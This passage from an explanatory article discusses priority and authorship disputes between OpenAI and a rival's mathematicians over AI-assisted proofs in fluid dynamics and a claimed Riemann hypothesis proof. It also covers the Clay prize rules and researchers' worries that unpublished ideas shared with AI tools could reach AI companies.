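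Bubeck's objection is about the employer. OpenAI understandably did not want a rival's employee to write up its proof, and a company can decide who writes its announcements. But an author list should show who did the work and who will defend it. OpenAI could have avoided the problem by having its own researchers sign the paper and cite the pair's work, which is close to the first offer.

Alpöge has since described his own work with AI more straightforwardly. On 20 November he wrote that he believed he had discovered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, "working with Claude". Two organisations that specialise in Lean certified the proof the next day. Port reports in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi* that Alpöge supplied the initial strategy and that Claude later proposed several surprising and important steps. Alpöge works for the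 company that makes Claude, so there was no outside user whose ideas the developer might have taken.

### Priority when the developer is also a competitor

Mathematicians usually give priority to whoever first proves a result and makes it public. Of the September results, Buckmaster and Alpöge clearly have priority by that standard on the forced Euler equations, and OpenAI has it on the forced Navier–Stokes equations. The two sides largely agree on this.

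The argument is mostly about how OpenAI came to be first. Understanding AI explains that mathematicians consider it bad form to hear about someone's promising early results and then rush to finish the work before that person does. If everyone did this, they would all have to keep their work secret until it was ready to publish. The article accepts that some of OpenAI's conduct might have been reasonable in a race with Anthropic, another rich company.

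That defence is stronger for 1 September than for the following days. The rumours OpenAI had heard were about an effort at Anthropic, and nobody owns a problem that has been open for decades. Once Buckmaster had written that this was a private project, someone at OpenAI could have told him about the agents. He might then have chosen to publish sooner, or the two sides might have agreed on a joint announcement before either had a finished result to protect. But his email was vague about the problem, so it did not establish that both sides were trying to prove the same theorem.

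The quarrel can also draw attention away from the people whose method both sides used. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, as Quanta Magazine reported, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. OpenAI's 166-page proof mentions their research. Credit for earlier work also mattered to Grigori Perelman, who solved the only Millennium problem for which Clay has recognised a solution. He turned down the $1 million prize partly because the institute had not also honoured Richard Hamilton, whose work he had relied on.

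Clay said on 11 September that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be "deliberately unhurried". Under its rules, a solution must have been in print in a qualifying publication for at least two years and have won general acceptance, so a proof published in September 2026 could not qualify before September 2028. The rules let Clay give the prize to one person or divide it, but they do not mention AI, according to Port. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize, so the institute may never have to decide whether a company's agents can win it.

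### What scientists can still tell the machine

Buckmaster still uses Anthropic's tools and has access to Codex, but he no longer enters ideas that he considers original, according to NDTV's *OpenAI's 377 Math Findings 'Destroyed Careers Of Young Mathematicians'*. This protects his ideas, but a person who shares only routine tasks with agents gives up much of their benefit. Mathematicians such as Marc Lackenby got the most from agents by working through unfinished arguments with them.

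Keeping quiet may not be enough either. Buckmaster points out that panels that review research proposals have to summarise them, and suggests that reviewers may use language models to do it. An applicant's plans could then reach an AI company even if she had never used its products. A firm promise not to train on private research would help if outsiders could check it, but it would not have prevented the rumour of 1 September, which passed from person to person.

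The wider argument has grown since then. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that more than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter warning that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. OpenAI has been consulting an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton on how to release results, and it published the October manuscripts with rules for revising and citing them. Citation rules can help to credit Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose papers anybody can read, but they are much less help to someone like Mestre, who says he typed his unpublished finding into Claude.
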